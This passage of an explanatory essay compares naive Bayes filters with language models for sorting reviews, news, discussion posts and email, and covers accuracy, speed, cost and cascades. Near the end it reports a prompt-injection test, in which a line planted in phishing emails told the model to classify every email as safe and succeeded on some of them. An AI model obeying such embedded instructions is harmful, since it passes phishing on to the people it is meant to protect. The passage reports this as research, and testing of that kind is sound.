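In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), Sada, Mishin and colleagues tested how much of an advantage this is. They used complement naive Bayes, a version that Jason Rennie, who wrote ifile, introduced with colleagues in 2003. It scores a category by how badly a text fits the combined word frequencies of all the other categories. With only two categories, such as spam and ham, this is close to the ordinary method. The program also counted pairs of neighbouring words and gave less weight to words that occur in many texts.

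The three main tasks were to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, to sort news stories into four topics, and to sort messages from online discussion groups into 20 topics. Naive Bayes learned from 10,000 labelled examples on the first two tasks and 11,314 on the third. Some of the language models received only instructions, while others were "fine-tuned", or trained further on labelled examples.

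| Classifier | Labelled examples | Reviews | News | Discussion groups | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | all | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% | 0.03–0.14 ms |
| Logistic regression | all | 88.7% | 88.4% | 67.3% | 0.04–0.15 ms |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | fine-tuned | 93.5% | 90.6% | 67.2% | 5.4 ms |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | fine-tuned | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% | 42–97 ms |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | none | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% | 13–19 s |
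| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | five | 98.0% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 9–17 s |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | none | 98.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 14–32 s |

Naive Bayes was far behind on reviews, where the opinion often depends on how words combine. On news topics it scored 89.1%, against 89.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model when given no examples. Three larger models, with 120 billion to a trillion parameters, scored lower on news, at 83.2% to 88.2%. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

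The tie on news is less certain than it looks. Sada and colleagues tested naive Bayes on 2,000 stories but the language models on only 500, which leaves a margin of error of almost three percentage points. In a later experiment in the same paper, naive Bayes alone scored 85.6% on news and the language model 88.8%. Most likely, this experiment used only the 500 stories, and naive Bayes did worse on those than on the full set. The paper's significance test, with a p-value of 0.07, also fits a gap of about three points much better than one of a tenth of a point.

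The researchers suspected that the Amazon reviews were in the language models' original training data, because the collection has long been public. They therefore tested short financial news posts labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the 27-billion-parameter model 73.0%. The results may have reversed because the language model had memorised the reviews. Another possible reason is that naive Bayes had learned from examples where the annotators drew the line between neutral and bullish, while the language model had no such examples.

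#### How many labels naive Bayes needs

Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labelled examples to catch up with the 27-billion-parameter model on the discussion groups. With that many, it came close on news, but it never caught up on reviews within the 10,000 examples available. Few people have 10,000 sorted messages when they start using a filter, though a company or a provider can collect that many quickly. These figures may not apply to spam filtering, which has only two categories and many tell-tale words. Graham's filter worked well with about 8,000 messages, and SpamBayes with far fewer.

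Comparing simple and complex methods is fairer when both are trained on the same labelled examples. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than naive Bayes on all three main tasks, by 76% on reviews, 39% on news and 18% on the discussion groups. The much smaller DistilBERT overtook naive Bayes on reviews and news with only about 250 examples, but never did so on the discussion groups.

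The next table applies Hand's and Friedman's measures to these results, comparing naive Bayes with the best model on each task.

| Task | Errors from guessing | Errors of naive Bayes | Errors of the best model | Naive Bayes' share of the gain | Naive Bayes' errors as a multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 50% | 11.8% | 2.0% | 80% | 5.9 |
| News | 75% | 10.9% | 6.7% | 94% | 1.6 |
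| Discussion groups | about 95% | 28.8% | 23.7% | 93% | 1.2 |

Twenty years of much more powerful models have left Hand's observation largely intact for sorting by topic. It holds less well for judging opinions.

#### Speed and cost

On one computer, naive Bayes classified 7,979 texts a second on an ordinary processor. A language model with about 1.5 billion parameters classified 200 a second on a graphics card, so naive Bayes was 40 times as fast. On another computer, it was 486 times as fast. Sada and colleagues estimated that the language model used 1.7 joules per text and naive Bayes about 0.02.

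The larger models that produced the accuracy figures were slower still. A mail server that handles a million messages a day could run naive Bayes on all of them in about two minutes. At 13.6 seconds per message, the 27-billion-parameter model would have to process about 157 messages at once, continuously, to keep up. It spends much of that time writing out its reasoning before it answers, so it would be faster if it wrote less. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which answers directly, took 42 milliseconds per news story and could classify a million in under 12 hours.

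### Passing on the doubtful cases

A mail server can use different methods for different messages. Sada and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which naive Bayes classifies each text and reports a probability for its answer. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the text goes to the language model. A higher threshold sends more texts to the language model, which costs more.

On news, the cascade sent 24% of the stories to the language model and scored 89.6%, better than either naive Bayes (85.6%) or the language model (88.8%) alone. On reviews, it had to send 68% to match the language model's 97.8%, though sending 43% was enough for 97.2%. On the discussion groups, naive Bayes scored slightly higher than the language model in this experiment, so sending texts on only added computation.

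SpamBayes' "unsure" class would suit a cascade that sends only doubtful messages to the language model. If 5% of a million daily messages were unsure, the language model would be processing about eight at a time instead of 157. However, the cascade depends on naive Bayes marking doubtful messages as unsure. It would confidently classify a spam padded with enough innocent words as "ham", and the message would never reach the language model.

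### Recent tests on email

None of these tasks involves email, and accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. Recent tests on email have their own gaps.

Kulal and colleagues tested logistic regression based on word counts, but not naive Bayes. They measured performance by F1, an average of recall and precision that is high only when both are. Logistic regression scored 92.4% on phishing from the same years as the training mail and 79.0% on later phishing. A small neural network that represented each word by the words that tend to appear near it fell from 99.2% to 86.6%.

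These results support only half of Hand's argument. Each method lost about 13 points when the mail changed, more than the original 7-point gap between them. But the neural network kept its lead, which one would not have expected from Hand's argument. It caught about 900 more of the 4,491 later phishing emails than logistic regression did, but it also marked about 800 of 22,458 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with about 330 for logistic regression. The simpler method might be the better filter for a user who cares most about legitimate mail.

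The test has two weaknesses. Logistic regression was limited to 100 words and phrases, whereas Graham's filter of 2003 had 187,000 tokens. Also, all the legitimate mail came from Enron in 1997–2002, while the phishing came from other collections and later years. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising Enron's mail rather than by detecting phishing.

Other studies test language models without comparing them to a word-counting filter. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) report an F1 score of 96.1% for GPT-4, which was given no examples, and 93.2% for a smaller model they fine-tuned. GPT-4 did better even though the smaller model was trained and tested on mail from the same five collections, which normally makes a test easier.

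Spam was much harder than phishing to recognise for models given no examples. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 23,100 emails, made up of 3,300 originals and six machine-written variants of each, into phishing, spam and valid mail. From the subject and body alone, the model reached an F1 score of 93.9% on phishing but recognised only 29% of the spam and marked most of the rest as valid. Adding the sender, links and attachment names improved the phishing score but lowered the share of spam recognised to 25%.

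This is probably because an advertisement's text does not show whether the recipient wanted it. A filter can learn that only from the user's own corrections. The same study cites a test in which conventional classifiers trained on old public collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on emails written by a language model, so the corrections have to be recent.

Language models may also lose too much legitimate mail. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 180 safe and 20 phishing emails, without a word-counting baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest precision, consistent with catching 16 phishing emails and flagging 3 safe ones, a false positive rate of 1.7%. GPT-4o caught all 20 phishing emails but flagged about 6 safe ones. With so few emails, the true rates could be quite different. VHA's Bogofilter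 blocked 3 of 5,000 legitimate messages in its first test, though on different mail.

Hasan and colleagues also added a line to phishing emails telling the language model to classify every email as safe. This worked on 1.3% of the emails with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2% with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Grok-3. Newer models may resist it better. A naive Bayes filter does not have this weakness because it does not follow instructions, and after a few corrections it would treat the words of that line as evidence of phishing.

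### When word counts are enough

None of these four email studies ran a trained naive Bayes filter and a language model on the same person's mail in the order it arrived, so the choice between them is still partly a matter of judgement. For a person or small organisation whose spam is mostly advertising, a naive Bayes filter is probably enough if somebody keeps correcting its mistakes. A better classifier would save such users from deleting a few spams a week, but running it might cost more than the time saved is worth.

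A large email provider has more reason to use a stronger model, because even a small difference in the error rate affects millions of messages, and it has enough labelled mail to fine-tune one. Word counts are also a poor choice for someone who has no labelled mail yet, or who needs to judge a message's meaning rather than its topic.

Simple classifiers fall short most clearly on targeted fraud, since a fraudulent request can read just like a real one. Passing messages to a more complex classifier only when naive Bayes is unsure would not help, because naive Bayes would confidently classify the fraud as legitimate. A provider would have to choose which messages to examine more closely using other signs, such as a request for payment from an address that has never written to the recipient before.
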